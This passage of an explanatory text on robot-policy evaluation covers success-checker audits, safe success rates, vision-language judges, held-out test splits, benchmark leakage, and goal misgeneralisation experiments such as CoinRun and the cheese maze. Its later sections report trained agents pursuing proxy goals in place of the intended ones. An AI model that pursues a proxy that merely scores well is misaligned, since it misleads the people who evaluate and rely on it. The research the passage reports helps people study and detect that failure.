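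Benchmarks for software agents, which write code or operate websites, have the same weakness, and researchers began auditing them earlier. UTBoost (2025), cited by Song and colleagues, added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real programs. The extra tests changed the scores of 24% to 41% of the leaderboard entries. These figures are not comparable with the 9.1% above, because an entry's score changes if even one of its many verdicts does. Software is easier to audit because auditors can often settle a disputed verdict from logs and test results, while for a robot they may first have to produce a motion that exposes the defect.

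### Success that ignores harm

A checker can match its instruction perfectly and still ignore harm, which is the problem SafeVLA-Bench measured. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot moves the can without first removing the bottle, the bottle falls, but the rollout counts as a success because the can reaches the plate.

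The remedy is to record harm separately from success. Let $S_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if it breaks a safety condition. The safe success rate over $N$ rollouts is

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

The safe success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the goal without a violation. Subtracting it from the ordinary success rate gives the unsafe success rate. Dividing the unsafe success rate by the ordinary success rate gives the share of successes that were unsafe.

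Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks, each with at least one safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In 27 tasks the hazard is present at the start, like the bottle on the can. In 40 it arises during the movement, for example if the robot carries a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses. In the other 30 it lies in the final state, so the simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal to check whether, say, an orange rolls off its plate. Four general-purpose policies, none trained on these tasks, reached the goal in 33.7% of rollouts but did so safely in 9.8%, so about 71% of their successes were unsafe.

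Safety instructions did not solve the problem. A general reminder to work safely raised the safe success rate only to 10.1%. A specific warning, such as not to move the can before relocating the bottle, lowered it to 5.9%, mainly because the policies then completed fewer tasks overall, safely or not.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure under the name "hard success rate" and counts collisions as harm. It records a collision if the robot shifts a non-target object by more than 1 cm, turns it by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°) or presses on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. Three policies were tested on 80 household tasks, first in clean scenes and then with 6 to 15 obstacles in the space that the demonstrated motion passes through. The best policy, π0.5, had a success rate of 70% and a hard success rate of 66% in clean scenes. With obstacles, the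 rates were 61% and 48%. Across the three policies, 6% to 7% of successes involved a collision in clean scenes, compared with 21% to 30% in scenes with obstacles.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to tasks from two existing benchmarks, RoboCasa365 and the tabletop benchmark LIBERO. Many of the rules concern the order of events, which a check of the final state cannot capture. For instance, a robot that has touched raw food must sanitise its gripper before touching clean items. Depending on the policy, robots broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of rollouts on RoboCasa365 and in 3% to 27% on LIBERO.

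| Benchmark | Scenarios | What counts as harm | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeStage | Each has a direct but unsafe route | The hazard built into the task | 71% of successes |
| RoboPRO, clean | Household tasks without obstacles | Collisions | 6–7% of successes |
| RoboPRO, cluttered | The same tasks with obstacles in the way | Collisions | 21–30% of successes |
| SafeManip, RoboCasa365 | Existing household tasks | Any broken rule in eight categories | 29–42% of all rollouts |
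| SafeManip, LIBERO | Existing tabletop tasks | Any broken rule that applies | 3–27% of all rollouts |

These percentages differ so much partly because they measure different things. SafeManip's figures include failed rollouts, in which violations are more common, so they are not comparable with shares of successes. The percentages also depend heavily on the scenarios. Luo and colleagues designed every task to tempt the policy into a violation, so their 71% measures how policies handle hazards, not how often hazards occur in a normal kitchen. RoboPRO shows the effect of scenarios most clearly, because obstacles alone at least tripled the unsafe share for the same policies under the same definition of harm.

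Training may also explain some of the difference. The policies in RoboPRO had learned from demonstrations by a planner that avoids collisions, whereas those in SafeStage had no training on its tasks. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained policies on demonstrations they had checked for safety, and 6% to 21% of the successes were unsafe. All these figures also depend on the thresholds used. RoboPRO lets a bystander object move 1 cm, twice the limit in SafeVLA-Bench.

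A low violation rate can also mean that the robot hardly moved. Peng and colleagues found that untrained versions of their policies were "safe" in 78% to 83% of rollouts but completed the task in less than 2%. In half to four-fifths of the safe rollouts, the robot never touched a relevant object. The safe success rate avoids this problem because an idle robot scores zero.

A policy that does more also has more chances to break a rule. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. They compared three versions of Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1.5, each trained on different data. With more training, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the number of violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

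The rules that detect harm need the same scrutiny as the checks for success. Luo and colleagues compared their rules with human judgements of 240 videos. People agreed with 96% of the violations that the rules flagged, and the rules caught 99% of the violations that people saw.

### Vision-language models as judges

On a real robot, evaluators have no simulator state to read. The easiest substitute is to check the robot's joint readings, but these give little information about where the object ended up. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated such a check on two tasks and collected 500 rollouts per task that passed it. The robot had not transferred the cube from one arm to the other in 47.6% of the cube rollouts, and had not inserted the peg in 31.8% of the peg rollouts. Bedi caused these failures deliberately by varying the friction and the objects' positions,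 so the percentages do not show how common false successes are in practice.

In the experiment, a classifier trained on joint velocities caught 97% of the false successes with the cube but only 65% with the peg. One that used the object's position and size in the final camera image caught 99% with the cube and 94% with the peg. The joint-velocity classifier would probably do worse on a real robot, because the differences it relied on were around one part in a thousand, well below normal sensor noise.

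Many developers now give the recording and the instruction to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. In *FailBench* (2026), Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, most of them real robots. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

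The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. It did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved where, but badly when it depended on physical contact. No judge scored above 0.60 on recordings of assembly work, where a part may stop just short of its socket.

Errors of this size distort comparisons between policies. Suppose a judge mislabels 23% of successes and 23% of failures. A policy that succeeds in 90% of rollouts will appear to succeed in about 72% (0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23). One that succeeds in 50% will still appear to succeed in 50%, so the measured gap between them will be about 22 points instead of 40.

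A judge that labels almost everything a failure can still score high accuracy if most of the test recordings are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the recordings in that test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 recordings from the same source, it labelled 58 as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes. All five specialised detectors in the study scored below the general models they were trained from, although the difference was negligible for two of them.

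The stronger general models may have the opposite bias. Gemini 3 Flash identified only 12 of 30 scripted kitchen recordings as failures, though all 30 were. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of another model, Gemma 4, on some of the recordings it had misjudged. The reasoning often mentioned that something was unclear, but the model still classified the recording as a success. In one case the robot had dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the reasoning described the apple as in the bowl. They checked only a few cases informally, so this suggests a cause but doesn't establish one.

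Simple remedies helped a little. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much. The study's best model dates from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. Evaluators should measure the error rate of whichever judge they use on recordings of their own task, because Gemini's scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source of the recordings.

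### How to audit a success checker

An audit starts with a description of the finished task, written from the instruction before anyone reads the checker's code. It should include the harm that would make a completed task unacceptable. The auditors then compare this description with the code and stage rollouts in which the two might disagree. They need incomplete executions, valid alternatives to the demonstration, and completions that cause harm. For the warehouse robot from the first section, whose checker is a floor sensor in the addressed bay, they might stage these:

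| Staged rollout | Correct verdict | Floor sensor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel falls off and the robot arrives without it | Failure | Success |
| The robot crosses the sensor and drives on with the parcel | Failure | Success |
| The robot sets the parcel down in the bay but stops short of the sensor | Success | Failure |
| The robot delivers the parcel after crushing it against a shelf | Failure | Success |

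Someone who has not seen the code should judge the recordings. After each fix, the auditors rerun the expert demonstrations and all the staged rollouts, because fixing one error can introduce another.

Staged rollouts reveal defects, but because the auditors chose them to be difficult, they can't show how often the checker is wrong in normal use. To estimate that, evaluators should draw random samples from the policy's own rollouts, some that the checker labelled successes and some that it labelled failures, and have people judge them without seeing the labels. If $s$ is the reported success rate, $f$ the share of reported successes that are false, and $g$ the share of reported failures that were really successes, then

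$$\text{corrected success rate} = s\,(1-f) + (1-s)\,g$$

On RoboTwin, π0.5 had a reported success rate of 46.2%. The repaired checkers reversed 10.2% of its successes ($f$) and 1.6% of its failures ($g$), which gives a corrected rate of 42.3%. Evaluators should publish $f$ and $g$ beside the success rate, with the sampling error of each. They should also estimate them separately for every policy they compare, because the values can differ greatly between policies. On the bell task, $f$ was 0% for LingBot-VA and 100% for π0.5.

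## Held-out scenarios and what passing them shows

Even with a correct success checker, a success rate describes only the scenarios in which evaluators ran the policy. If the policy also trained on those scenarios, it may have succeeded by memorising them. Evaluators therefore keep some scenarios out of training and run the policy on both sets. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap:

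$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{held-out}}(\pi)$$

A policy that succeeds in 95% of training scenarios and 80% of held-out ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. The value of a small gap as evidence depends on how the held-out scenarios differ from the training ones.

### Four ways to hold scenarios out

| What is new in the test | Example for the warehouse robot | Claim that a good score supports |
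|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same aisles, with new starting positions and people from the same scenario generator | The policy will do about as well on further scenarios from that generator |
| Combination of known factors | Heavy parcels on wet floors, after training on heavy parcels on dry floors and light parcels on wet ones | The policy can handle these factors together |
| Value outside the trained range | 25 kg parcels, after training on parcels up to 20 kg | The policy works somewhat beyond its training range, up to the tested value |
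| Task | Collecting empty crates, after training only on deliveries | The policy can apply its skills to that task |

Success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on others. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a real robot arm that had to put a named object into a named container. It succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts with objects from its training demonstrations and in 11 of 20 with new objects. It succeeded in 9 of 20 when the containers were also new, and in 16 of 40 when the surroundings were new too.

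A policy can fail on a new combination of familiar parts. In the same study, π0.5 succeeded more than 80% of the time on each of two tasks, storing items in a box and placing an object on a plate. When a single instruction combined the two, its success rate fell sharply. It typically tried to put everything into the box and never moved on to the plate.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers used to train and test game-playing policies on the same levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun to separate training levels from test levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a seed number, so researchers can make as many new levels as they want.

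They trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for the same number of steps each, and measured how many levels the policies completed. These are some of the results for a network design called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, new levels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
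| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |

With 500 training levels, the policy almost never failed on those levels but failed on one in five new ones. The number of levels needed to close the gap between training and new levels depends on the network and the game. A simpler network still had a gap of 11.8 points at 4,000 levels. In a maze game, the gap was 11.7 points at 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

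*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The researchers also trained policies on a fixed sequence of levels, in which the character had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, the policies became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the same policies did so badly that they had evidently learned almost nothing about the game in general.

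These figures come from the networks of 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence of how many scenarios a current policy needs. Researchers still use the test design, however. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition based on Procgen at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later ones.

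### Reading the gap against a reference

A policy that has learned nothing has no generalization gap, since it does equally badly on training and held-out levels. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) therefore compared trained policies with one that chose its actions at random on the same levels. In Miner and Heist, two of the games, the trained policies had almost the same gap (1.55 and 1.54 points of return). But on held-out levels they scored 5.93 in Miner, against 1.17 for random play, and 2.88 in Heist, against 3.15 for random play, so the policies trained on Heist had no measurable skill on new levels.

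The score also depends on how the evaluator turns the policy's output into actions. These policies assign a probability to each action, and an evaluator can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained policies scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, which is worse than random play. Keshari examined eleven published codebases that tested policies on held-out Procgen levels, and nine did not explicitly set which method to use.

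Keshari trained most policies on a small computing budget, and the two rules would differ less for policies that strongly prefer one action. Still, measuring random play takes only minutes and prevents a serious misreading of the results. Random motion almost never succeeds with a robot arm, so a simple scripted controller would be a more demanding baseline there.

### Splitting an existing set by design

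Developers of driving systems often have a large set of recorded scenarios and no generator. If they split the set at random, the test scenarios will resemble the training ones. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, propose a way to split such a set deliberately, using two functions. The first, $c$, describes each scenario $s$, for example by a number. The second, $f$, uses that description to decide where the scenario goes:

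$$f(c(s)) \in \{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}$$

Developers train and tune only on the seen scenarios. To test whether the warehouse robot copes with crowds, they could define $c$ as the number of people in the aisle and use $f$ to withhold the 15% of scenarios with the most people. They can change $c$ to test a different factor without collecting new data.

Navarro and colleagues applied this to about 45,000 scenarios from a driving dataset published by Waymo. They tested models that predict where vehicles will go. Each of their three benchmarks withheld about 15% of the scenarios:

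- The first withheld the scenarios with the most background road users, meaning those that do not affect the car's decisions. It also deleted these road users from the test scenarios, which ideally should not change the predictions for the car.
- The second withheld the scenarios with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as those in which other vehicles cross the car's path.
- The third described each road network as a graph, grouped similar graphs and withheld the most distinct groups.

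The table gives the average change from seen to unseen scenarios across five models. The position error is the distance between the predicted and actual final positions, for the best of six predictions. A collision means that a predicted path came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path.

| Split | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
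| Safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Road layout | +13.0% | −5.4% |

A developer who used only the random split would have concluded that the models generalise almost perfectly. The splits also rank differently on the two measures. The safety-relevance split had the smallest rise in position error of the three designed splits but the only rise in collisions.

Part of each change may be due to difficulty instead of novelty. One of the five models was deliberately naive and received only the car's own past movement. Deleting other road users could not have affected its input, yet its position error rose by 12.3% on the first benchmark, so the withheld scenarios must have been harder for it. On the road-layout benchmark, where the withheld roads were mostly simple straight corridors, its error fell by 4.6%, while the error of a model called AutoBot rose by 36.6%. To isolate the effect of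 novelty, evaluators can include some of the withheld scenarios in a second policy's training data, then compare the two policies on the rest.

A small relative loss is also a poor reason to prefer a model. On the first benchmark, AutoBot's error rose by 27%, more than twice the naive model's percentage increase, but it reached only 3.3 m, compared with 12.8 m for the naive model. Navarro and colleagues therefore score quality (accuracy relative to the naive model) separately from stability (accuracy relative to the same model's results under the random split). Ranking the models by stability almost reversed their order by quality.

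These were open-loop tests of predictors, so the percentages do not apply to control policies. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences between models are unreliable. The splitting method works for any set of scenarios that developers can describe.

### LIBERO: a test that only looks held out

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created the *LIBERO* benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another. They wanted to measure how much earlier tasks help with later ones and how much the robot forgets. They generated 130 tabletop tasks, with instructions based on templates, and recorded 50 human demonstrations of each. Testing a robot on tasks it has trained on makes sense for measuring forgetting.

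Researchers later adopted LIBERO as a general test of robot policies. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 papers included LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Researchers usually train on demonstrations of the same tasks that appear in the test, as *VLA-$\Delta$* (2026) does with 1,693 demonstrations from four groups of tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, surroundings, objects and success condition are the same in training and testing, and that only the objects' starting positions change slightly. By the classification above, LIBERO therefore tests only new random seeds.

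Scores on LIBERO are now so high that they barely separate policies. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that could not read instructions and received only a learned code for each task. It averaged 97.6%, so a high score does not show whether a policy understands language. Changing the scenarios is more informative. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.8% on LIBERO but 80.0% on a perturbed version.

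### How test information leaks into training

The most direct form of leakage is a training set that contains near-duplicates of the test scenarios. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark with 24 fixed starting arrangements for each of four tasks. The rules allow any training data, but developers usually train on recordings of a real robot, so a high score seems to show that a policy can cope with the move from reality to simulation. The team instead recorded five scripted demonstrations around each test arrangement, moving the objects by at most a few millimetres and turning them by up to 15°. Small models trained on these succeeded in 91 of 96 test runs, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a model about 40 times larger with broad training. A similar small model trained on the usual real-robot recordings never succeeded.

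Shared assets cause a less obvious kind of leakage. If a simulator uses the same ten shelf models in training and testing, a new arrangement of shelves does not test whether a policy recognises an unfamiliar shelf. This is harmless if the real warehouse has only those ten models, but the results cannot support claims about other shelves.

Choosing between versions of a policy by their test scores also leaks information, as it does with a ground-truth score, and so does adjusting the training settings after seeing each result. If developers save 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 90% and test each in 100 rollouts, the best score will average about 95% by chance.

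LIBERO has no separate validation set for choosing which saved version of a model to report. Jiang and colleagues' small model averaged 97.6% when they picked the best saved version for each group of tasks, and 95.1% when they used the final versions. Some of the difference may be real, because policies can get worse late in training. But this 2.5-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, so a comparison means little unless everyone selects versions in the same way.

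Researchers who reuse a test set for years might also fit their policies to its scenarios. Jiang and colleagues checked this by drawing new starting positions for the LIBERO benchmark from its original generator. The success rates of three published policies changed by less than one percentage point, so there was little sign that the policies had been fitted to the exact test scenarios.

Fitting to a narrow range of scenarios was the bigger problem. In the most common version of CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, developers train on three table scenes and test on a fourth. The blocks on the table start in varied positions during training, but always in the same positions during the test. Jiang and colleagues drew new test positions from within the training range. The policy X-VLA had completed all five tasks in 709 of 1,000 test sequences with the original positions, but did so in only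 459 with the new ones. Two other policies also got worse. The new positions were no more unusual than those in training, so CALVIN's standard score had overstated how well these policies handled ordinary starting positions.

To prevent leakage, developers should split the original layouts, objects or recordings before generating variations, so that all variations of one original end up in the same set. They can then find the most similar training scenario for each test scenario and inspect the closest pairs. They also need separate sets for training, choosing between versions and final testing. If they change the policy after seeing the final result, they need a new final test set.

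### Three splits for the warehouse robot

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot have 6,000 simulated scenarios, modelled on 10 sites. Each site has 20 aisle layouts, and each layout has 30 seeds, which determine the starting position, the parcel and the movements of people. The developers first set aside two whole sites. At each of the other eight they set aside four layouts, and in each remaining layout six seeds. They train a single policy on what is left and get these invented results:

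| Scenarios | Number | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,072 | 97% | – |
| New seeds, known layouts | 768 | 96% | 1 |
| New layouts, known sites | 960 | 88% | 9 |
| New sites | 1,200 | 71% | 26 |

The relevant success rate depends on the planned deployment. If the company will run the robot in the same aisles, it should expect about 96%. If it rearranges its shelves every season, it should expect closer to 88%. For a customer with a different warehouse, the relevant figure is the 71% in the last row, but it is uncertain because it averages only two new sites. If the robot succeeded in 84% of scenarios at one site and 58% at the other, the average is a poor prediction for a third, even with 1,200 rollouts. To predict performance at new sites, the developers need more held-out sites, since extra rollouts at the same two will not help much.

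None of these splits would reveal that the robot heads for the end of the aisle instead of the addressed bay, because the bay is at the end in all 6,000 scenarios. CoinRun's original test had the same limitation, since the coin was at the far right in both training and test levels.

### Can a finite test set represent an open world?

A real warehouse will sooner or later contain something that no test included, such as a burst pipe or a loose balloon. Passing a finite held-out set therefore cannot support a claim as broad as "the robot works in warehouses". Evaluators can instead state the range they tested and limit their conclusion to it. For example, they might write that the warehouse robot succeeded in 88% of 960 simulated deliveries in new layouts at eight known sites, with dry floors, parcels up to 20 kg and at most six people in the aisle.

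Wibowo and colleagues offer a checklist for describing such a range. They divide each step of a policy's interaction with the world into five parts that can change: the starting conditions, what the policy observes, how the system carries out the policy, how the world responds and how it assigns reward. None of the studies they selected for review had tested a change in what the policy observes or in how the system carries it out. For the warehouse robot, such changes would include a dirty camera lens and a worn motor.

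A stated range still covers only the conditions that someone thought to record, and it might well have omitted whatever made the shirt-folding policy fail in the reorganised laboratory. Even when developers can split scenarios by more precise descriptions, there is good reason to hold out whole sites, because a new site changes many conditions at once, including some that nobody has listed.

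## Scenarios that separate the intended goal from its proxies

Suppose the warehouse developers change their generator so that the addressed bay is not at the end of the aisle in 1% of scenarios, in both training and testing. A robot that always drives to the end can succeed in 99% of held-out scenarios. If unrelated problems cause 3% of each robot's runs to fail, this robot scores about 96%, while one that goes to the right bay scores 97%. A few hundred rollouts cannot reliably detect that difference. If the held-out set has only 100 scenarios, there is a 37% chance that none of them has the bay elsewhere.

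Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The reward is correct in every scenario, but in training it rarely favours going to the addressed bay over going to the end of the aisle. Evaluators can expose the problem with a test set in which the two goals always require different behaviour. On that set, the robot that heads for the end of the aisle would score 0% and the other would score 97%.

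### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing scenarios

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such scenarios formally. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions. Let $V_R(\pi, c)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $c$, scored by $R$. A scenario is non-distinguishing if

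$$\arg\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde R}(\pi, c) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V_R(\pi, c)$$

In words, every policy that is best at the proxy in that scenario is also best at the intended goal. A scenario is distinguishing by a margin $m$ if at least one policy that is best at the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than $m$:

$$V_R(\pi, c) < \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi', c) - m$$

Moving the bay does not always produce a useful test. If a fallen shelf blocks the addressed bay, every policy fails to deliver, so the scenario is non-distinguishing. If the shelf blocks the end of the aisle, no policy can achieve the proxy. All policies then tie for best at it, including some that never deliver, so the scenario counts as distinguishing. But it gives little information about a robot that heads for the end, since that robot can't get there. Testers should make sure the robot can reach both places.

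### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally in deep reinforcement learning, using modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, they moved the coin from its usual place beside the right-hand wall to random reachable places. The policy still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

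A character that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often a policy would collect a coin it could not see. The trained policy collected the coin more often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement reduced it further.

In a maze game, the policy learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. It then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Training with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner did not solve the problem. The policy kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

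A second maze tested whether the policy followed colour or shape. The policy had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and in the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The training reward was equally consistent with "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line", so the designers have to decide which they wanted before they can score the result as a success or a failure.

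In the last game, the player uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the policy made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes headed for the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Collecting keys was a useful step towards the goal, but this proxy had never matched the goal exactly, even in training.

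### Why training can settle on a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about when training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result, which could be any such policy. A share $\alpha$ of training scenarios and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment scenarios are distinguishing by a margin $m$. The rest are non-distinguishing.

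The first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximises average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $\beta m$ short of the best intended return there.

The proof uses a policy that always follows the proxy. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing training scenarios and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In deployment it loses more than $m$ in each distinguishing scenario. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $m = 0.8$, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Its likelihood depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

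The second theorem uses regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return in a scenario:

$$\text{Regret}_R(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi', c) - V_R(\pi, c)$$

Suppose training minimises the largest regret over all scenarios instead of maximising the average return. If the policy can observe everything relevant about the scenario, some policy acts optimally in every scenario, so the minimum largest regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every scenario. Its average return is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any mixture of those scenarios, even one containing only distinguishing scenarios.

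The guarantee covers only scenarios in the set. It also gets weaker if the policy can't observe something relevant. For example, if a parcel has no readable label, no policy can choose the right bay every time.

### Using regret to find distinguishing scenarios

Evaluators can use regret to look for scenarios that separate the intended goal from a proxy without knowing what the proxy is. A policy that ignores the intended goal has high regret wherever that goal was achievable. Low return is a poorer guide because it can also mean that the goal was impossible. A robot gets a return of 0 whether it fails to reach a blocked bay or drives past an open one, but its regret is 0 in the first case, because no robot could have done better, and 1 in the second.

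Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this difference by training policies on scenarios selected for low return instead of high regret. In the maze with cheese in a corner, about 80% of the selected scenarios were unsolvable under most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the generated mazes with corner cheese. The resulting policies did badly even in mazes where the proxy and the intended goal agreed.

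To calculate regret, evaluators need to know the best achievable return. In a small maze, an algorithm can find the shortest path to the cheese. When the best return can't be computed, evaluators can use the highest return that any policy has achieved in that scenario. For a robot arm, a scripted expert that completes the task provides a lower bound on the best return. These substitutes can miss the failures that evaluators are looking for, because a scenario appears to have no regret if no policy has ever done well in it.

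### Results in three grid worlds

The researchers tested their theory in 13-by-13 mazes with a mouse as the agent. In the first type of maze, the proxy was the top left corner, where the cheese usually lay. In the second, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. They encoded the dish six times in the mouse's observation to make the mouse more likely to pursue it. The third type was a version of the keys-and-chests game.

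The researchers varied the share of distinguishing scenarios in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested each policy on 256 new scenarios, nearly all of them distinguishing. Ordinary training on randomly drawn scenarios produced policies that pursued the proxy until the distinguishing share reached about 10% in the corner and key mazes, or 1% in the dish maze. The 2% share that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

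Training that repeatedly selected high-regret scenarios usually required fewer distinguishing scenarios than ordinary training. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of the scenarios were distinguishing ones. The strongest version calculated regret exactly and made edited copies of the scenarios it selected. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, even 1 in 100,000. But when the same method had to estimate regret from past returns, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze, because high returns were so rare in the distinguishing scenarios that the estimates were misleading.

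A single average can also hide gaps in what a policy has learned. The researchers took one corner-maze policy from each training set-up and tested it in 122 versions of the same maze, moving only the cheese. Some policies reached the cheese in most positions but failed in a few. Evaluators should therefore test many positions for the bay, since success halfway along the aisle doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

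### Three measurements that identify a wrong goal

A low score on distinguishing scenarios could also mean that the policy is incompetent. To tell the difference, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made three measurements:

- the return for the intended goal on distinguishing scenarios
- the return for the proxy on the same scenarios, even though no policy had trained on that reward
- the return for the intended goal on non-distinguishing scenarios

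Policies that did badly on the first measurement did well on the other two, which suggests that they had learned the wrong goal. In the key maze, where the proxy was hard to define, the researchers counted the keys the mouse carried. The distinguishing scenarios had at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the mouse was collecting them for their own sake.

These invented results show how the measurements would distinguish four warehouse robots:

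| Robot | Delivered, bay at the end | Delivered, bay elsewhere | Stopped at the end, bay elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 94% | 1% | Intended goal |
| B | 97% | 3% | 93% | Wrong goal |
| C | 97% | 5% | 6% | Ability does not carry over, or an untested proxy |
| D | 20% | 4% | 5% | General incompetence |

Robots B, C and D would look almost identical if the developers measured only the success rate on the distinguishing scenarios. The developers still have to check that robot B is able to turn into bays partway along the aisle. They can train it briefly on those turns, and they can also put a barrier just beyond one of the bays so that it can't drive on.

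The measurements are easiest to interpret if a rollout can satisfy either the intended goal or the proxy, but not both. In the dish maze, reaching either the dish or the cheese ends the run, so the agent can't reach both. In the warehouse, a robot can cross the floor sensor and drive on, so testers should record where it finally leaves the parcel.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

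Many robot policies receive a written instruction along with camera images. If the human demonstrations used for training always show the same task in a given scene, the policy can learn to infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. Standard LIBERO tests use the same pairings of scenes and instructions as training, so they cannot reveal whether a policy relies on this proxy.

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, positions and instructions in LIBERO tasks to test whether robot policies were responding to them. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx", the robot carried out the original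 task. Policies also reached for an object's usual position after the researchers had moved it. Success rates above 90% on standard LIBERO fell to 0% under some of these changes, though π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts on one group of tasks with moved objects.

These tests show that the policies respond too little to relevant changes, but do not show that the policies learned the wrong goal. No action is correct if the target is missing or the instruction is meaningless. If the object has moved, the robot may be unable to reach it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes the same patterns and cautions that they do not by themselves show that memorisation is the cause.

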